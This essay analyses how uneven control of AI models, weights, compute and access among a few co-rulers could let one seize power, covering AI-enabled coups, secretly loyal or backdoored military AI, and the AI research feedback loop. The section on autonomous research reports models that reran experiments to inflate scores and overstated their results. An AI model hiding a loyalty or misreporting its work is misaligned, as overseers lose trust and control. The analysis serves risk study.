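# Unequal control of AI and compute among co-rulers, and the rapid power shifts it could cause

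## Shared rule, advanced AI and promises that nobody can enforce

Co-rulers are a few people who jointly hold final power over a state or a larger territory, with nobody above them to enforce their agreements. Juntas and politburos have come close to this, and political scientists have long asked why some such groups hold together while others end with one member ruling alone. If AI systems did most of the work that soldiers, officials and researchers now do for rulers, the co-ruler who controlled the best systems might soon be able to remove the others, and the others might see this coming. No group of this kind governs today, so anyone who reasons about one has to extrapolate to an AI-run state from mathematical models of bargaining, the record of past regimes and the present course of AI development.

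Suppose three people, A, B and C, rule a country together, and AI systems run its army and administration. The three have agreed to split the state's revenue equally and to settle large questions by majority vote. A controls the country's most capable AI model, which is a few months ahead of anything B or C can use. A has kept the agreement so far, but B and C have to consider what A will be able to do in a year, and what reason A would then have to keep sharing the revenue.

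*Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a longer invented case. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a nine-seat Oversight Council. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the seats, and it also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the compute behind American AI, but the council's economic models forecast collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize the council outright but have no need to. *Extreme power concentration* calls the scenario very stylised,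 and it isn't evidence that such an outcome is likely. It does show how Apex could gain this much power without ever holding more than a third of the original seats, by controlling the systems and advice that the other members rely on.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Large undertakings have so far needed large numbers of people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Armies and tax services need many people too. A ruler has to pay, persuade or frighten the people who staff them, and some may still refuse.

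In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described how would-be dictators depend on other people. A head of state who wants to dismantle the checks on the office needs an ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind. A general who launches a coup needs the rest of the army to believe that it has already succeeded. Davidson takes this point from Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters capture radio stations and announce a victory to bring one about. Even after a coup succeeds, the country has to function. Davidson recalls that discontent with one military government in Ghana spread so widely that the officers eventually handed power back.

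Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Law and moral conviction have presumably also helped keep them aligned, so "only" may be too strong. The argument about co-rulers requires just the narrower point that people whose work a ruler depends on can withhold it.

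This dependence protects the members of a ruling group from one another. If officers loyal to B command a third of the army, A cannot use that third against B. Once machines replace the officers, B's safety depends on whose orders the machines follow.

### Loyal machines, secretly loyal machines and exclusive access

Control over AI depends on control over compute, model weights and training runs. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run it. A training run produces or modifies the weights, and so shapes what the model can do and whom it obeys.

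Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let someone seize power without needing human support. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The paper focuses mostly on coups against existing states, so applying its risk factors within a small ruling group extends its argument slightly.

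Singular loyalty is the most straightforward risk factor. A commander has to earn a human soldier's allegiance and can lose it, whereas developers could train a robot soldier to obey one person. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be completely legal to programme military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, because there will be pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, but it worries about how the rules would be made in practice. In one of its illustrations, a government buys AI soldiers during an international crisis. They are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. The problem would be worse with three co-rulers, because a robot that must obey "the government" would have no clear instruction if A ordered the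 arrest of B.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the whole government while advancing one person's interests. Forethought describes how the loyalty might spread. A chief executive whose staff are already obedient AI systems orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation designs its successors in the same way, and eventually one of these successors runs military hardware. Researchers have demonstrated the basic mechanism by building "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goal until they can act on it. Nobody has shown it surviving several generations of models and the testing that an army would do before deployment. Detection gets harder as the builder's technology becomes more advanced than the inspectors'. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of the military systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% defaulted to inaction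 in a constitutional crisis. The reasoning comes from human coups, where a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the rest of the army stood aside.

Exclusive access to the best model can give A an advantage over B and C even if no AI system is disloyal. In their scenario, this is the risk factor already present on the first day. As long as A can keep the model to a small circle, A might have better strategic advice, better hacking tools and faster weapons research. Executives or officials could demand such a restriction on grounds of security or productivity, and they might be sincere. Exclusive access can also increase the other risks, since a ruler with a much stronger model could use it to plant loyalties in AI systems that weaker models fail to find.

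Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than existed then, and that an AI's loyalties, open or secret, matter only once institutions are using it. 80,000 Hours gives reasons why nobody might get far enough ahead: commercial competition could stay strong, AI-driven AI research could stall and let laggards catch up, and progress could come less from expensive training and more from spending compute when a model is in use, which more companies could afford. In any of these cases, B and C could probably obtain a model about as good as A's, and the premise of the scene would no longer hold.

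*AI-Enabled Coups* briefly mentions that a coup leader who started out with human supporters could later replace all of them, even the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. Co-rulers are each other's closest allies, so if they could not enforce their promises to each other, one of them could replace the others in the same way.

### No court above the rulers

Co-rulers cannot sue each other over a broken agreement, as business partners can. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by the political scientists Boix and Svolik, explains why. The rulers divide what the literature calls the spoils (income, offices, territory and influence over policy). An authority strong enough to guarantee that division would also be strong enough to check the rulers, and they want to keep that kind of power for themselves. The agreement therefore rests only on the parties' ability to hurt each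 other. If the leading ruler cheats, the allies can punish the cheating only by rebelling in favour of someone else.

The threat of revolt is a crude way to enforce a bargain among rulers, because revolt is too drastic a response to a small theft of power and those who join a failed one are punished. Yet regimes with some form of shared rule are common. By Boix and Svolik's count, most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party, and between 1950 and 1990 the share with a party stayed between 80 and 90 percent. Regular meetings in these bodies let members see more of what the others are doing, which makes the bargain more stable, but only while the threat of revolt remains credible.

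Boix and Svolik use a simple model to make "credible" precise. The ruler holds a share λ of all the power in the country, and notables (people with local influence) hold the remaining 1 − λ. The ruler needs a share of at least κ, which is more than half, to stay in office. A ruler with less than κ has to recruit allies who hold the missing κ − λ, and promises them a share β of the benefits of government for each unit of power they bring.

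Suppose, with invented numbers, that governing takes 0.55 of the power (κ) and the ruler holds 0.40 (λ). The ruler then needs allies who hold the other 0.15. These allies receive 15% of the benefits if β is 1, and 30% if they bargain it up to 2. If λ rises past 0.45, everyone else together holds less than 0.55, so no coalition without the ruler could stay in office. Once λ passes 0.55, the ruler can govern alone, whatever β the allies negotiated earlier. Boix and Svolik analyze only the case where the ruler needs allies and the allies have an alternative, which here means λ below 0.45. Extending the arithmetic suggests that the allies lose the ability to replace the ruler before the ruler stops needing them, so the deal can lose its guarantee while it still appears to be working.

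The model predicts that rulers abandon power-sharing institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly in their favour. Boix and Svolik tested this on data about legislatures in dictatorships, using the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins for such shifts. Both were related to the existence of legislatures in the predicted direction, and they read the history of the Soviet Politburo as further support. This is decent evidence that the balance of power matters, but it is indirect, because neither stand-in measures how much power a ruler had, and most of these regimes had one dominant figure from the start, whereas A, B and C begin as equals.

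### Dividing the spoils and dividing power

In the worked example, β and λ moved independently, which is the source of most trouble among co-rulers. The division of spoils determines what each ruler gets this year, while the division of power determines who would win if the agreement broke down. Relative power is a ruler's chance of winning if the co-rulers fight, from 0 to 1. Boix and Svolik's λ plays a similar role, but it is a share of power, not a probability.

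Suppose A, B and C each start with relative power of one third and take a third of the revenue. A year later, A's relative power is 0.9. The three could leave the revenue shares unchanged, or A could offer B and C more. Neither step would restore what B and C have lost, because A can reverse any payment the following year and they can no longer do much about it. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now.

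Spoils and power are not fully separate. Boix and Svolik point out that allies may value their benefits partly because they can use them to pay followers and build local influence. In an AI-run state, revenue would buy chips, so an equal split of income could help B and C keep pace with A, provided they can buy capability faster than A's lead grows. But an agreement that gave A the data centres and compensated B and C generously in cash might look fair in the budget and still give A control of the country.

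### How likely such a group is

It is hard to say how likely it is that so few people would ever hold final power, but *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If the chance that both assumptions hold is 60%, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is about 14%.

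More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company leader alone come to about 8%. The main obstacle to those is the company's home government, which can watch the company's power grow and is strong enough to intervene. nonplus warns that the ranges are wide and that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. It seems fair to conclude that one person who has thought hard about the question considers the possibility serious, and to treat the 23% as a rough figure.

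The 23% is also not the probability of shared rule, since "fewer than 25" includes a single dictator. The alliance between a head of government and an AI company most resembles the scene with A, B and C. The head of government brings legal authority and the armed forces, the company brings the model, and each has reason to wonder how long the other will need it. A faces an obstacle similar to the one that keeps the company figure low, because B and C may see A becoming too powerful while they still have the means to stop it. Among co-rulers, though, using those means may itself start the fight.

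The argument that AI would turn co-rulers against each other is a chain of four claims, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. One co-ruler controls markedly more of the AI than the others do.
2. This advantage produces a large shift in relative power, too fast for the others to catch up.
3. Because of the shift, no division of the spoils is acceptable to every ruler, since whatever A promises for later depends on A's choosing to pay.
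4. The bargain fails and conflict follows, either because the weakening rulers strike while they still can or because A waits and then removes them.

Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, granted the earlier ones, would put the whole chain at about 41%.

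## What a ruler controls: weights, compute, training runs and access

The first claim in the chain is that one co-ruler controls markedly more of the AI than the others do. This could mean a lead in weights, compute, authority over training runs or control of access. Whoever administers the accounts, keys and permissions for a running system controls access to it. One person could hold all four, but today different people usually hold them, and a ruler could lose each in a different way.

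### Weights can spread within hours

A model's weights are a computer file, so B can have the same model as A without taking anything away from A. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability because weights can spread worldwide within hours. A single disgruntled engineer who gave B a copy could therefore erase whatever part of A's lead came from having a better model. A might not notice, since the original would stay where it was. A also could not get the copy back, and deleting weights works only on copies that somebody can find.

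If B stole a copy of A's model, B would still be at a disadvantage, because it would need compute to run the copy and A may already be training a successor. If A had secretly trained the model to favour A, the copy would also favour A and could pass information from B's offices to A. B could retrain the model, which takes far less compute than building one from scratch, but wouldn't know what hidden behaviour to look for.

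Governments have tried to restrict the movement of both weights and chips. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips. That was a political choice, so it is weak evidence of which is easier to control. A better reason to think chips are easier to control is that they are physical goods, which customs officers can inspect.

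### Compute is scarce and physically exposed

Two rulers can split a data centre between them, but they cannot use the same chip at the same time, so giving one ruler more chips leaves the other with fewer.

Compute is also slow to build. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that speed mattered more than electricity prices or tax breaks. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A co-ruler who fell behind would face queues for permits and grid connections, though a ruler might be able to order officials to skip some of them. Very few rulers could make their own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs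 in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

A data centre has a fixed location, so soldiers can occupy it, and it draws its electricity from a grid, so whoever controls the grid can switch it off. Other rulers can usually see that it exists, but they can't tell from the outside whether it is processing tax returns or training A's next model.

Existing compute can change hands by contract, much faster than anyone can build more. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch uses as its unit.

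Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that build the leading models only partly overlap with these five. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been using the most. Together, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

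On these figures, no leading developer had close to ten times the compute of its main rivals. OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI. But the estimates are a year old, and Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it grew as fast in 2026, roughly 70% of today's compute came into use after the date of the estimates.

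The figures also count companies, which courts and governments can restrain and a ruling group could rearrange by decree. How much compute the group had to divide would depend on the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Italy and South Korea, by contrast, have no publicly known major cluster in operation.

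### Training runs shape every later copy

Every copy of a model starts with the abilities and loyalties from its training run, so whoever directs the run shapes all the copies, as far as training methods allow. Plotters in a human coup have to win over the army unit by unit, but A would have to train loyalty into the model only once.

This kind of control is hard to divide. B and C could demand a vote on A's training plans, but the run produces one set of weights, and the model cannot obey all three rulers when they disagree. Control is also hard to seize later. If C's soldiers occupied the data centre, C could stop the current run or direct the next one, but until the next run finished, C would have to rely on a model that A's people had made.

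People without authority over a training run can also influence it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders, along with hacking and political subversion, among the ways to take over the AI systems that control a military. The attackers could come from an enemy state, the companies that build the systems or the government itself. A successful hacker could command the weapons, while most other attacks would only disable them.

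This is probably the hardest of the four kinds of control for other rulers to observe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that companies may never release some of them. It also concedes that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally. Likewise, A could have a new model for months before B and C heard of it, unless someone on A's staff told them.

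### Whoever administers access can lock others out

A can lock B out of a model by changing a permission, without moving any chips or weights. A can restore access just as quickly, which makes a lockout useful as a threat. A can also give the other rulers different levels of access, for instance last year's model for B and twenty copies of the current one for C. B would notice a lockout immediately but might not notice a switch to a slightly weaker version. B also might not know who reads the logs, and if B asks A's model how to resist A, A will probably find out.

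*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the two governments whose companies make the most capable models have already shown the legal power and political will to decide which other countries may use them. Segal suggests in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies could also cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a way for armed forces that depend on commercial models to keep control of how they are used. The state would own the software that routes requests to the models, authorises actions and keeps the logs, so it could replace one supplier's model with another's. On this view, owning that software matters more for control than owning every model. This seems right as long as a comparable replacement exists. If only A's model can do a certain job, B gains little from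 being able to replace it.

### What a locked-out ruler could download

B's most obvious replacement is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If B ran a copy on B's own chips, nobody could revoke B's access to it, but it would be somewhat worse than the best closed model, which people can use only through its developer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better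 open-weight model.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which matters more to someone planning a seizure of power or trying to survive one. Lee and Barry (2026) tested this for Epoch AI in October and found a lag of six to seven months, reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for somewhat older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

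The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be a better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work.

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users who defend computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The selected users, who were looking for flaws to fix, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a downloadable model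 with similar abilities. A co-ruler with the same head start could have used that time to break into the other co-rulers' systems.

So a ruler who lost access today but had enough chips could probably run a model three to seven months behind the best public ones. It is much less clear how long one ruler's lead would last inside a future ruling group. Raschka warns that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so A's real lead could be longer than public comparisons suggest. The lag is also this short because some companies choose to publish their weights, and they could stop, or the group could ban downloads. A spy in A's laboratory could instead cut the lag to a few days. How much a lag of several months matters also depends on how much AI improves in that time.

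### Ten times the workers, or the only new model

A lead in compute would work differently from a lead in models, as an invented example shows. Suppose rulers A and B have identical weights, and each running copy of the model, or AI worker, needs ten chips. B has 10,000 chips and can run 1,000 workers, while A has 100,000 chips and can run 10,000. The number of workers is a ruler's compute divided by the compute each worker needs. Each worker needs the same compute for both rulers here, so ten times the compute means ten times the workers.

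How much A's extra workers help depends on the work. Ten thousand workers can search software for flaws or read intercepted messages about ten times as fast as a thousand can, because the job splits into pieces. They can't speed up a negotiation or a chain of experiments as much, because each step has to wait for the one before. B's thousand workers might also be enough to protect B, if defence takes less effort than attack. B already has the same weights as A, so stealing them wouldn't help. B would have to build, rent or seize more chips.

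Now suppose that A and B have 10,000 chips each, but only A has the newest model. If the older model needs ten chips per copy and the new one needs twenty, B can run 1,000 copies and A only 500. The two might perform about equally well on routine administration, but A has the advantage in tasks that only the new model can do. If the older model cannot break into a well-defended network at all, running 1,000 copies of it doesn't help B. For as long as this gap lasts, A could have a weapon that B cannot counter. A single leak of the new model's weights to B would end this advantage, but it would not reduce a tenfold lead in chips.

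Neither lead translates directly into relative power, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting one into the other. For example, having ten times as many workers doesn't mean that A would win ten fights out of eleven.

### A president, a company head and a security chief

So far A alone has controlled the AI, but control could easily be divided among the co-rulers. Suppose the three co-rulers are a president, the head of the leading AI company and the chief of the security forces. The president can legally license, regulate or nationalise the company. The company head's staff train the models, keep the weights and administer access. The security chief's forces guard the data centres and the power stations that supply them.

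Today, too, different parties can have legal rights to, possession of and technical control over the same compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors may own part of a data centre, and that the owner may have pledged it as security for a loan. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, OpenAI earns some of the revenue but doesn't operate the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that a developer in this position may be unable to move that compute to its own research.

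The American government faced a related problem in its dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while, Segal notes, the military was using Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran. The Pentagon still relied on the product of a company it had legal means to punish.

Stead and Hobbs point out that one actor could gain a lead in AI instantaneously, by hacking the systems, giving them specific loyalties, or seizing control through policy, force or coercion. The three rulers are suited to different methods:

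| Move | What the ruler gains at once | What the ruler still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The president nationalises the company | Legal title to the weights and the data centres | The keys, unless the engineers cooperate, and the buildings, unless the guards do |
| The security chief occupies the data centres | The chips, and the ability to switch them off | Readable weights, if the company has encrypted them, and the staff to train a successor |
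| The company head locks the others out | Sole use of the best model | Control of the buildings and the electricity, and protection from arrest |

If the guards are human, the security chief would probably prevail. The company head can act within minutes, but the security chief can arrest the company head within hours and demand the keys. A presidential decree has no effect until the guards or the engineers carry it out.

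Automation could reverse this. If the guards are robots that run on the company's model, the company head may be able to disable them before they can enter the building. If the company has trained a secret loyalty into them, the company head could command them. The security chief would then control the buildings only as long as the company head allowed it.

The chief could reduce this dependence by running the robots on a separate model, with its own chips and power supply. Even an open-weight model that is six months behind may be good enough to guard a building. Each of the three rulers would then still need something that another had. The company head could undo this arrangement by winning the contract to upgrade the robots.

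## How a lead of a few months could become dominance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability for the last couple of years (Cotra 2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*), and none has come to dominate the other two. The second claim in the chain therefore needs a reason why a lead of that size among co-rulers would greatly shift relative power before the followers could catch up. The reason usually given is the AI research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

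### A growth equation for AI research

AI research uses labour and compute. The labour is having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, which people or AI systems can do. The compute runs the experiments that show which ideas work. The research produces better software, meaning better training methods and model designs, which let the same chips train a more capable model or run more copies of an existing one.

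Let S stand for the quality of the software, L for research labour and C for experiment compute. A simple growth equation is:

growth rate of S = k × L^a × C^(1−a) ÷ S^b

Here k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as a laboratory can hire. If AI does it, L depends on S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI workers. In the simplest case, doubling S doubles L. If the stock of chips also stays fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(a−b), so progress speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b.

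Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets a at 0.55, following a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Each doubling of S then multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each further one needs 1.3 times as much effort as the one before. The second doubling then takes 5.3 months and the third 4.7. If each needs 1.8 times as much effort instead, the second takes 7.4 months and the third 9.1. So progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. The shrinking intervals in the first case add up to about four and a half years, by which point the equation implies infinitely good software, so it has to stop holding before then.

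The feedback loop may also be stronger than in the simplest case, because better software can make AI workers smarter as well as more numerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that in some fields exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

The same paper estimated in March 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let AI research labour grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. The paper argued that once AI did as much research as people, a century's worth of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. It expected the trends to slow, but training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they ran into shortages of power and other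 limits.

The 25-fold increase in workers wouldn't make research 25 times as fast. With a at 0.55 and no extra chips for experiments, software would improve about six times as fast at first, but the speedup would shrink as ideas got harder to find.

### Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is an outside group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Its staff also saw internal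 data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

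These numbers cover well-specified tasks, and messier work may be improving more slowly. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

A doubling of the pace is what the feedback loop would produce, but it isn't proof of the loop, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, when AI did little AI research. At about that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

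Anyone who looked only at published models could have missed the change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public scores also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Co-rulers who judged a rival only by the models it chose to release could miss a similar change.

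Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic first warned that it might soon meet the threshold in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. In the amended S-1 of November 2026, it said that it had. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so the filing adds a forecast to METR's measurement but doesn't confirm it.

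Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed an early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger boost to research labour, partly because more training compute improves models even if the software stays the same. If software supplies about 60% of the growth in capability, as the trends of early 2025 roughly imply, software has to improve 2.7 times as fast to double overall growth. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Cotra also gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.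 Ideas have also become harder to find, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. It is encouraging that these estimates are close, though each is uncertain.

### Chips for experiments could hold the loop back

Economists have objected that AI labour can't speed up research much if the number of experiments stays the same. Ten times as many researchers would have ten times as many ideas, but most of those ideas would have to wait for chips before they could be tested. The growth equation above assumes that labour can partly replace compute. With a = 0.55, ten times the labour and the same compute make research about 3.5 times as fast. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, ten times the labour wouldn't speed up research.

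Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled although its compute growth has not sped up. This could not have happened if compute were already a strict bottleneck. Davidson concedes that the bottleneck could still appear later, which was always the more plausible version of the objection. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scale, so discovering them would require bigger training runs. Davidson concludes that progress could keep accelerating by itself once AI does all the research, but that it "still could go either way". Full automation would in any case make progress two to three times as fast.

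Tadepalli questions the premise of this reply. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Doubling the pace through labour alone takes about 3.5 times the labour when a is 0.55, but doubling both labour and experiment compute also doubles the pace. After allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's summary, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what it found. This doesn't rule out an increase in experiment compute, because a company can move chips from serving customers to running experiments. Anthropic could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how much experiment compute it added.

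Whether AI progress depends more on experiments or on research labour matters to co-rulers who are dividing up data centres. If experiments are the bottleneck, a ruler with the best model but a third of the chips can't extend a lead very fast, and the other rulers' chips give them some protection. If labour matters more, having the best model may be enough to extend the lead quickly.

### Agents still fail at whole research projects

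Experiments that leave AI to do research alone have given much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

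Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch corrected for how much it slowed training and excluded gains from improper reruns. Fable's method didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning had flagged that this would inflate the result. In their write-ups, both also overstated how new and useful their methods were. The human paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were released later, but they still fell short of its result.

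In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which also rests on two case studies, argues that benchmarks can hide this weakness because they mostly use narrow tasks with easily verified results.

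These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR measured what a company's staff achieve with AI, whereas Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on its own. A model that can't choose a good research question can still save a researcher weeks of coding. The negative results come from only three projects, and newer models have since replaced the ones Epoch tested. But the results do show that the full loop, in which L consists entirely of AI, had not begun by the autumn of 2026. Forecasters have also guessed too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

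People are already becoming the slow part of the process. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A ruler in a hurry could remove people from the process, including anyone who might object or warn the other rulers. The ruler would then depend on research that no person had checked, and the models in Epoch's test slanted their results when the work went badly.

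### A three-month lead when progress speeds up

In June 2026 Cotra argued that if AI enormously accelerated AI research, the same gap in calendar time would become a much larger gap in capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a thought experiment in which the events of the century after 1925 happen ten times as fast. Only three months would then have separated the launch of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, so a country three months behind would have been just starting its bomb project when the leading country used its first bomb in war.

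For a worked example, suppose that B now has the lead, that A is three months behind, and that C plays no part. The capability ratio r is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment:

r = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every six months, B is half a doubling ahead and r is 2^0.5, or about 1.41. If it doubles every month, B is three doublings ahead and r is 2^3, or 8.

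The ratio r can grow even if A makes no mistakes. If A has the same resources as B and repeats each of B's steps three months later, B's lead stays at three months, but r rises from 1.41 to 8 as progress speeds up. The ratio falls again when progress slows down, and if B reached some ceiling, A would reach it three months later and r would return to 1. B's advantage would be greatest when progress is fastest, and it might not last long.

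Three months is a realistic lead today, at least among publicly available models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. The two doubling times are harder to judge because there is no agreed definition of "twice as capable".

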